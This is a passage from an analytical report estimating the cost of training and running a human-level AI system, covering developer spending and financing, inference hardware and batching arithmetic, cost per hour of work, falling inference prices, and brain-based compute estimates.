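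Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending shows that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of that year. In the same proportions, salaries would add about $24 billion to $28 billion to the cost of the reference programme. But both companies have tiny compute budgets, and a developer that buys hundreds of times as many chips is unlikely to hire hundreds of times as many people.

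### What developers have spent

Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. The $1 billion figure was too high for OpenAI at least, which spent about half that on all its final training runs in 2024. Renting the hardware for Grok 4's training run, which was a tenth the size of the reference run, would have cost about $700 million on the same assumptions, or more if its reinforcement learning ran at low utilisation.

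There is no sign yet of a $10 billion training run. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If final training runs took the same share of that $5.93 billion as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months. OpenAI has more to spend. It has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but a $10 billion run would still take a fifth of that, and the same budget has to cover serving its customers.

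The forecast is more accurate if it refers to the purchase price of the chips. The chips in the largest data centre of September 2026, equal to about 700,000 H100s, would cost $17.5 billion or more at the reference prices. Anthropic and OpenAI also each spend more than $10 billion a year on their whole research programmes, assuming that OpenAI spends at least a fifth of its compute budget on research.

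Cottier and colleagues' projection has been fairly accurate so far. They expected the amortised cost of the largest run to reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend implies about $310 million for a run in mid-2025, and their method gives roughly $370 million to $560 million for Grok 4. The reference run would be well above the trend, at about four to six times the $1 billion they projected for the start of 2027.

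No developer is close to spending $100 billion on a single training run. Barak thought a human-level system might never get built if the run cost more than that. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI puts the growth at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Even the total annual compute bill of either company is well below $100 billion, but it may not stay there for long. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts by stated amount will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. If two thirds of that went on research, as in early 2026, Anthropic's research spending each year would almost equal the cost of the entire reference programme. The final training runs might still account for only $7 billion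 of that.

### Who could afford to be first

Many large companies and most rich governments could pay the $7 billion rental bill for training. Far fewer could pay for the whole project, because the developer has to secure a cluster that costs $40 billion to buy and fund years of experiments before it knows that the final run will work.

The largest technology companies could buy such a cluster out of their ordinary budgets. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. At that rate, they spend the purchase price of the reference cluster every two to three weeks. Analysts expect the five companies' capital expenditures to exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

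OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside money to grow. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Lenders have since lent nearly $50 billion for that infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

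The largest of these loans would pay for a cluster of about the reference size. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee. Epoch AI notes that the guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the lenders of the $4.5 billion are also last in line for repayment.

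Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the leading developers in the near term. A newcomer would find it hard to follow them. Anthropic needed fast-growing revenue and the backing of a large supplier to get its loan, and few other companies have both.

Lenders could still lose confidence. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over the coming years, about $70 billion of it due within 12 months, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, although this included a one-off $2 billion charge for matching donations. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now all spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in as cash.

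On these figures, the first developer to complete something like the reference programme would probably be one of the few companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. If Anthropic kept spending at its late-2026 rate, with two thirds going to research, it would need more than two and a half years to spend $70 billion on research. If its spending kept growing 4x a year, it would need a little over one year.

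### Cheaper followers

A company that comes second may need far less money than the first. Denain and Wu reason that if most research spending goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from the leader can avoid much of that spending. Just knowing that something is possible helps a competitor decide what to try. In the reference case, a competitor that could skip all the experiments would pay $7 billion instead of $70 billion, or less if algorithms had improved in the meantime.

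If this is right, followers should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs than leaders do. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits the prediction with 22.6%. But Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The small gap between leading AI developers and their followers is better evidence that catching up is cheap. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap has widened slightly since October 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI, although neither was at the frontier.

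A follower still needs the chips for a final run, and it can copy only what it can observe. If the first developer kept a human-level system for its own use, competitors would have none of its output to train on. They might still learn about the methods from staff who changed jobs, but they would have to repeat more of the experiments.

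## Estimating the hardware and cost of running one copy

Running the reference system would take at least nine standard H100 servers, which together would rent for about $144 an hour. Using them for a single copy would waste most of that money, because they could run dozens of copies for the same rent. On a modern rack, the cost falls to about $1 an hour per copy. But a copy may need many hours to do what a person does in one, which would make an hour's worth of human-level work cost more than $1. The first human-level system might also need so much computation per task that it costs more than the person it replaces.

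### How a model uses its chips

An AI chip contains processors, which do the arithmetic, and fast memory mounted beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The reference model's 5 terabytes of weights are far too large for one chip's memory, so its operator has to spread them over many chips that work together.

The chips then handle each request in two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes in detail. During the first stage, prefill, they process all the input tokens in parallel. For each token they store a set of numbers, called keys and values, that the model needs whenever it refers back to that part of the text. These stored numbers make up the KV cache, which is the copy's working memory. During the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. To generate each token, the chips have to move the weights and the copy's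 whole KV cache from memory to the processors.

Chips can move data and calculate at the same time, so each stage takes about as long as the slower of the two. In prefill, the chips read the weights once for thousands of input tokens, so the calculation takes longer. In decoding, they read the weights once for only one token per copy, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

Operators reduce this waste by running many copies in step, a practice called batching. One reading of the weights then produces the next token for every copy in the batch. Each copy still needs its own KV cache, which takes up memory and adds to the data that the chips have to move:

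time per token ≈ (weights + copies × KV cache per copy) ÷ memory bandwidth

maximum copies = (total memory − weights) ÷ KV cache per copy

The reference model uses only a fifth of its weights for any one token. But different copies use different weights, so an installation running many copies at once has to read nearly all the weights at every step.

### Memory and processing speed

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and its weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The hardware was a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with 13.4 terabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. Each user sent 8,000 tokens and received 1,000.

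Over those 1,000 tokens, the rack spends 869 milliseconds reading weights, however many users share it. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of data movement and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. With 100 users, the rack needs 919 milliseconds to move data but 150 for arithmetic. At about 870 users the two times are equal, at 1.3 seconds. Going from 100 users to 870 multiplies the rack's total output by six, while each user's text arrives only about 30% more slowly. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding more users slows everyone down without increasing total output.

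The example assumes that the operator uses the idle processors to read the next batch of requests while still generating responses to the current one. Another common technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This makes decoding about three times as fast but does not speed up prefill, so Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times.

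Longer requests make arithmetic more likely to be the bottleneck, because the chips have to compare each input token with all the earlier ones. At 25,000 input tokens, which is typical of AI agents writing software, the processors reach their limit at 130 users instead of 870. But an agent works in many steps, and its operator can keep the KV cache from one step to the next. The chips then have to process only the new tokens, so memory is again the bottleneck.

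Epoch AI built an index of chip performance around this case, with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones in each request. One of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips can do as much of this work as eight H200s, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Epoch AI's Jason Li found that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6 times in one year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The supply of HBM also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from memory shipments to estimate how many agents could run.

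*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents differ widely in how much memory and bandwidth they need for a given amount of arithmetic, depending on the model's design and the kind of work, so no single rating fits every job. Real installations also fall well short of their specifications. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model, the best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lowered Epoch AI's estimate for the GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

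### Trading speed for copies

An operator can choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. Dean calculated both extremes for a model with 10 trillion parameters, running on a chip that he expected a leading AI company to design for its own use by 2027. He assumed the chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, and would cost $600,000. Its memory and bandwidth would be similar to those of a rack of 72 GB300 chips, which has 20.7 terabytes and 576 terabytes a second.

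To run as many copies as possible, the operator loads the whole model onto each chip. The weights take 5 terabytes and Dean reserves 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for KV caches. He concludes this is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The chip must read 16 terabytes for every step, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

To make each copy faster, the operator can spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies. Each step then reads 5.3 terabytes at ten times the bandwidth, so each copy produces 1,350 tokens a second if the links between the chips are fast enough. Each copy runs 30 times faster, but output per chip falls by a factor of about 15 because each chip supports one copy instead of 440. Spread over four years, the chip's cost comes to $17 an hour. A million tokens would then cost about 24 cents from the slow copies and $3.50 from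 the fast ones.

Speed may be worth the extra money. A fast copy can finish in a day a chain of reasoning that would take a slow one a month, and dividing the work between more copies doesn't help when each step depends on the last. Dean guesses that a company automating its research would choose a speed between the extremes in 2027, then move towards faster copies as extra copies contributed less and less.

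Two of Dean's assumptions favour the larger number of copies. He fits 440 KV caches into 11 terabytes, which allows 25 gigabytes for each. With the model dimensions he gives, storing every key and value at 4 bits would take about 250 gigabytes per cache, so his result depends on compressing the cache about tenfold. Real models do use such compression. Kimi K2.6's cache, for example, takes only about 35 kilobytes per token, compared with 1.25 megabytes in Dean's example.

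Dean also doesn't account for the computation the chip must do. If all 10 trillion parameters are active, 440 copies at 45 tokens a second need about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, four times the chip's 16-bit speed. Current Nvidia chips are about four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. With the same speedup, this chip would have to run at its full theoretical 4-bit speed. The reference model has only 2 trillion active parameters, so it would need a fifth as much computation.

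### The reference model on H100 servers

A standard server holds eight H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Eight servers have 5.12 terabytes, so the reference model's weights would fit with only 120 gigabytes to spare, less than 2 gigabytes per chip. That is too little for the KV caches and everything else the chips must store. A ninth server raises the spare memory to 760 gigabytes. The nine servers contain 72 chips, which cost $144 an hour at the reference rent of $2 per chip.

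The rent is the same whether the servers run one copy or as many as fit in memory. If each copy needs 25 gigabytes for its KV cache, as in Dean's calculation, there is room for 30, and the cost per copy drops to $4.80 an hour. With Dean's figure of 3.6 terabytes a second for each H100 and Epoch AI's allowances for bandwidth and delay, each of the 30 copies would write about 13 tokens a second. Writing at that rate uses only 2% of the chips' 16-bit arithmetic speed, so dividing a fleet's total FLOP/s by the FLOP/s a copy needs can greatly overstate how many copies the fleet can run.

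A copy running alone would be faster, at about 56 tokens a second, because the chips would have to read only the active fifth of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, so the copy would produce text nearly seven times as fast as a person thinks. But it would cost $144 an hour, more than most professionals.

Adding servers increases the number of copies that can run much faster than it increases the rent. Eighteen servers cost twice as much as nine, but they have 6.5 terabytes of memory left after loading the weights, enough for 260 copies. The cost per copy falls to $1.11 an hour.

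### The reference model on current racks

The same weights would fit on 27 GB200 chips, or three eighths of a rack. A whole GB200 rack has the processing power of about 180 H100s, so at $2 per H100e-hour it would rent for $360 an hour. The table assumes the same rent for the GB300 rack. Throughout, it also assumes 25 gigabytes per copy, Epoch AI's allowances, and no speculative decoding.

| Hardware | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Rent per copy-hour | Rent per million tokens written |
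|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine H100 servers, one copy | 1 | 56 | $144 | $710 |
| Nine H100 servers, full | 30 | 13 | $4.80 | $105 |
| Eighteen H100 servers, full | 260 | 13 | $1.11 | $24 |
| GB200 rack, full | 336 | 12 | $1.07 | $25 |
| GB300 rack, full | 628 | 8 | $0.57 | $20 |

The GB300 rack has 50% more memory than the GB200 rack but the same bandwidth, so it can run many more copies, but each runs more slowly. It might well rent for more. If the rent were 50% higher, in proportion to its faster 4-bit arithmetic, a copy would cost 86 cents an hour and a million tokens would cost about $30. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should deliver about 2.2 times as much agent work per chip as the GB300, according to the Epoch AI estimates in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

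The amount of context each copy keeps strongly affects its cost and how many copies a rack can run. With 262,000 tokens of context, each copy would need about 330 gigabytes at Dean's rate, so a GB200 rack could run only 25 copies, each costing more than $14 an hour. If the reference model could compress its cache as tightly as Kimi K2.6 does, each copy would need 9 gigabytes and the rack could hold more than 900. A larger model would probably need more memory than Kimi does, so the real figure should lie between the two. An AI worker that keeps a whole project in its context could therefore cost many times as much as one that starts afresh on each short task.

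Reading tokens can be as demanding as writing them. If the 336 copies on the GB200 rack each read 25 tokens for every one they write, they use 59% of the rack's peak arithmetic speed, close to the 65% that Epoch AI found chips achieve in practice. Compressing the cache would then save very little unless the copies also reused what they had already read.

Prices suggest that such calculations are too optimistic. A rack that costs $360 an hour and produces 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 would generate a million output tokens for about 25 cents. Moonshot charges $4, which Epoch AI guesses is close to Moonshot's cost. Idle hours, older chips and longer requests may explain part of the sixteenfold difference. Software probably contributes too, since a GB300 running the later Kimi K3 reached only about half the performance that Epoch AI's index had predicted.

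### The cost of an hour's work

To compare the cost of AI with that of a human worker, we need to know how many tokens a job takes. Based on METR's tests, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a programmer an hour. At the price at the time, $10 per million output tokens, the task costs $1 to $10, while the programmer would earn $50 to $100.

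The reference model is much larger than GPT-5, which Epoch AI guesses has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. If the reference model needed as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same work, the task would cost $2.50 to $25 on a rented GB200 rack. A developer that owned its chips would pay roughly a third of that, at about 70 cents per H100e-hour. But if the true cost exceeded the calculated cost by as much as Moonshot's price suggests, the task would cost $40 to $400 on the rented rack, and the programmer might be cheaper.

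A copy writing 12 tokens a second would need between 2.3 and 23 hours for the task. Matching one human worker would therefore take between two and 23 copies, if the work can be divided among them. A single copy would need to write between 28 and 280 tokens a second to keep up with a person, which would require smaller batches and raise the cost per token.

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 applies the output price to every token, which can leave out a large expense for agents if the token counts don't include input. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI takes 90% off the input price for cached text and charges 25% extra to add new text to the cache. Suppose an agent reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, with 80% of the input already cached and the rest added to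 the cache. The output costs 3 cents, the cached input 1 cent and the new input about 3 cents, so input more than doubles the total. At this rate, a task with 100,000 to a million output tokens would cost about $7 to $71.

The employer also has to pay for failures and for the people who check the work. OpenAI recommends adding up everything spent on a set of tasks, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, and dividing the total by the number of tasks that met the required standard. If an attempt costs $5, succeeds half the time and takes a $75-an-hour employee ten minutes to check, each success costs $35, of which only $10 goes to the AI. A model that costs twice as much per attempt but succeeds 90% of the time would lower the cost per success to $25.

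### When the first system costs more than a person

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI's cost per hour of work rises steeply as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. A Hacker News commenter quotes his figures for GPT-5 as about $13 an hour on tasks that take people around 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. At those rates, a two-hour task costs about 25 times as much as a 45-minute one. OpenAI's earlier o3 model cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half the time.

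Ord adds that the customer pays this for an agent that fails at half the tasks. If every failure were obvious and the customer just tried again, o3's cost per success would double to $700 an hour. Failures that went unnoticed or did damage would cost more.

His argument matters for the first human-level system because developers demonstrate new abilities by letting a model think for longer, make many attempts and choose the best one. Each of these uses more inference, so a model may match a professional on a test well before it can do so for the same cost. *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study of benchmark costs, found that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, and warned that benchmarks may therefore give a distorted picture of what AI can do per dollar.

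A hard test can take a lot of inference. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, and got about 27% of them right. Epoch AI also imagines a case where the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly would cost $50,000 to do it.

The estimate of $1 to $10 for GPT-5 is consistent with Ord's figures, since it covers tasks of about an hour, well within the model's range. But his figures show that the estimate shouldn't be extended to work that takes days or weeks. If human-level work includes projects that long, and cost keeps rising faster than task length, the reference model might need far more than a million tokens for each hour of human work. At $25 per million tokens, 14 million tokens would cost $350.

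A system that expensive would still have uses. Its developer might pay $350 an hour for research that its own staff could not do as quickly, and some specialists charge more. But it would not replace ordinary office workers, and the developer's chips would support far fewer human-equivalent workers than the number of copies they could run suggests.

### How quickly the cost falls

If the first human-level AI is expensive to run, its cost may fall quickly. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. They tracked over time the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, counting both the price per token and the number of tokens used.

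According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 81% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, in early 2025, at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things.

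| Measure | What it follows | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest model to reach a score on five benchmarks | 13x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software | 5x to 10x |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison | Cost of about 27% accuracy, April to December 2025 | About 5x |
| Ramp's business spending data | Average price US firms paid per token, March to September 2026 | About 3x |
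| Chip prices | Arithmetic per dollar, from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 | About 1.5x |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the fall to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Better hardware can't explain most of it. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which works out to growth by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year. Using fewer tokens can by itself reduce the cost substantially. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million output tokens to match o4-mini's FrontierMath score. Although each token cost more, the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

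The Ramp data track what companies pay, whatever model they use. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, while the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45%, so some of the price drop comes from customers choosing weaker models. Customers also can't change suppliers every time a cheaper model appears, so they save less than Emberson and Roodman's method implies.

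Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level. The average drop across the five benchmarks is 66% a quarter at first, or about 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or less than fivefold a year. This supports the view that the first human-level system would soon get cheaper, but the pattern is clear in only three of the benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* relays one possible explanation from the study, that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, the developer's own cost of running the system would fall more slowly than the price customers pay.

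Price cuts are also rarer for flagship models. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, while customers of the flagship Sol got faster service (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

All the capability estimates rest on tests, and developers may train models to do well on them. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this and note that a good score is not the same as useful work. Because they have only three years of data, they also warn against treating their figures as exact. The gap between tests and work matters most here, because nobody has measured how quickly the cost of a week-long professional project is falling. Ord's figures suggest that long tasks behave differently from single questions.

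If the fall in costs does carry over, the cost of human-level AI would not stay above human wages for long. A system that first did human-level work at $350 an hour would reach the programmer's $75 in about a year if costs fell 5x a year, and in about seven months at 13x. The imaginary $50,000 job would cost $500 to $2,000 after two years at the 5x to 10x a year that Epoch AI considers typical. Even if costs fell only because hardware got cheaper, at 1.5x a year, the $350 system would reach $75 in just under four years.

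## Judging whether much smaller hardware could be enough

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so professional work doesn't inherently need a rack of data-centre chips. Whether one ordinary chip could do it depends on how much calculation and memory the brain's abilities require, and on whether anyone can write software that needs no more than that. The first human-level system will probably need dozens of data-centre chips. Later versions might fit on a single gaming card within about two to five years.

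### Estimates from the brain

For his 2020 Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how much processing speed would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. An H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour in the reference case.

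Carlsmith relied most on what he called the mechanistic method. Neurons signal to one another by sending electrical pulses, or spikes, across connections called synapses. The method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

He multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and by 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought this range would probably cover learning too, and that the brain's other forms of signalling would add little.

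| Method | What it does | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Counts spikes through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Scales up an image classifier | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Functional (retina) | Scales up models of the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Limit | Finds the most an ideal computer could do on 20 watts | At most 7×10^21 |
| Communication | Compares how fast brains and computers move information | From 10^14 or less to 3×10^17 |

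The visual cortex calculation starts with a classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the classifier 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that this kind of work takes up about 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much calculation. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he calls these guesses "very made-up".

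Most of these figures are amounts that might be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares making these estimates to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one but not how few a better design could use. He also warns that the software may be very hard to create, and that speed alone doesn't determine whether a computer is adequate. Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its synaptic weights. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

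The reference model needs about as much arithmetic per second as Carlsmith's central estimate, or less. It uses 4×10^12 FLOP per token, and a copy that keeps up with a programmer would write between 28 and 280 tokens a second. It would therefore need roughly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which one H100 could supply at peak speed. But the weights are far too large to fit in one H100's memory, so memory is the main obstacle to running the model on small hardware.

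### Byrnes's case for a gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that a brain-like system would need little memory too. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, could run a human-level system at human speed. He defined human-level as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate allowed three years for people to make the algorithm more efficient after the knowledge of how to build such a system became widespread. If he is right, governments would struggle to control who runs one, because Nvidia had reportedly already sold 130,000 of the cards, mostly to individuals.

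To estimate processing speed, Byrnes used Carlsmith's mechanistic method with lower values, including 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per spike. He settled on 10^14 FLOP/s and considered even that generous, because simulating neurons is an inefficient way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, close to Byrnes's figure.

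To estimate memory, he guessed that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. He estimated that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and held about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. By these estimates, a person's knowledge of this kind would take up about one gigabyte, and the whole cortex would hold about ten. The card can read ten gigabytes 100 times a second.

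Byrnes raised the memory figure to 100 gigabytes in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his probabilities, because he had already left room for errors of this size. But the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system that needed the full 100 would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower storage. Byrnes thinks most human memories are dormant at any moment, which would make this easier.

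Several people replied that graphics cards are badly suited to brain-like networks. One commenter said that a card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas most pairs of neurons aren't connected, and that filling the gaps with zeroes would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. The same commenter thought memory bandwidth would be the real limit and that overcoming it would take about 100 RTX 4090s. An engineer who works on AI chips estimated that storing one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, or 68 terabytes, would take hardware costing perhaps $50 million. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argued for 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, which also comes to about 10^17 FLOP/s.

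Byrnes answered that software doesn't have to copy the brain synapse by synapse. AI models already write, recognise images and produce speech using 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. This is a good reply to the engineer, but it doesn't show that a model so small can do everything a person can. Another commenter objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by treating a 2022 language model as if it already had everything human language ability requires.

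A brain-like algorithm might also take little compute to train. Byrnes notes that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. At 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years is about 6×10^22 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the reference run. A thousand RTX 4090s could do that much computation in about nine days at full speed. Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the same idea but multiplies the result by 1,000.

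### Why the first system will probably be wasteful

Carlsmith and Byrnes estimate how much hardware good software would need. The first system that works may need far more, because its developer is unlikely to wait for an efficient design once an inefficient one succeeds. Developers also achieve new abilities by using larger models and more computation per answer.

Byrnes largely accepts this for systems below von Neumann's level. In early 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected human-level AI to need 3×10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which Byrnes thought was thousands of times too high. He added that a scaled-up language model might pass the site's easier test by brute force, and that such a model might be huge. The reference system, which can do most remote professional jobs, is closer to that case than to von Neumann. Byrnes mainly doubts his own estimate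 because researchers might miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale.

Training also favours large models. Byrnes suggests that a model needs spare capacity while it learns, because it has to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong. Once training has ruled out the wrong ones, a much smaller model can hold what remains. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. If Byrnes is right, they have to train the large model first.

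Byrnes thinks the first human-level system need not run on one of the world's biggest clusters, because people run far more experiments on small ones, and a startup or university group that found a much more efficient algorithm might get it working on whatever hardware it had. This could still happen, but the systems closest to human level in late 2026 are large language models from well-funded companies, so a small first system would probably require a breakthrough not yet made public.

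### How quickly smaller models catch up

GPT-4 was much larger than it needed to be for the scores it achieved. Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters. Google's Gemma 2, released fifteen months later, has 27 billion, a 67th of the size. Gemma 2 scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4's 31%, and also ranked higher on LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found a slower trend in data on more than 5,000 open-weight models. The model size needed to average 35% across six tests fell about tenfold in a year.

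In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with models that fit on an RTX 5090, the successor to Byrnes's card. The small models matched frontier scores from six to 12 months earlier. More recent scores suggest a similar lag. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose 35 billion parameters would fit on the card at 4 bits each. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a frontier model, had scored 144.6 about 11 months earlier. The margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months longer or shorter.

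The best open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, up from three in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. But many of these models are far too large for a gaming card. Kimi K2.6's weights alone take up 500 gigabytes, enough to fill 16 RTX 5090s, and the model also needs working memory to run. The four-month lag is a guide to how soon other organisations could run a comparable system in a data centre, while the lag of six to 12 months is a better guide to how soon one person could run it at home.

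### What compression keeps and loses

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter and reduces the time spent reading them. Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 could shrink from 700 gigabytes to 100 with only a minor loss of performance. Going below 4 bits does more damage. The AI Bench, a hardware review site, considers quality compromised in 2-bit and 3-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter model.

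Quantisation can't shrink the reference model much further, because it already uses 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits it would still take up 2.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 78 RTX 5090s. Making it much smaller would require cutting the number of parameters.

Developers can make a small model more capable by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version of that Qwen model. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, the score rose only from 70% to 74%.

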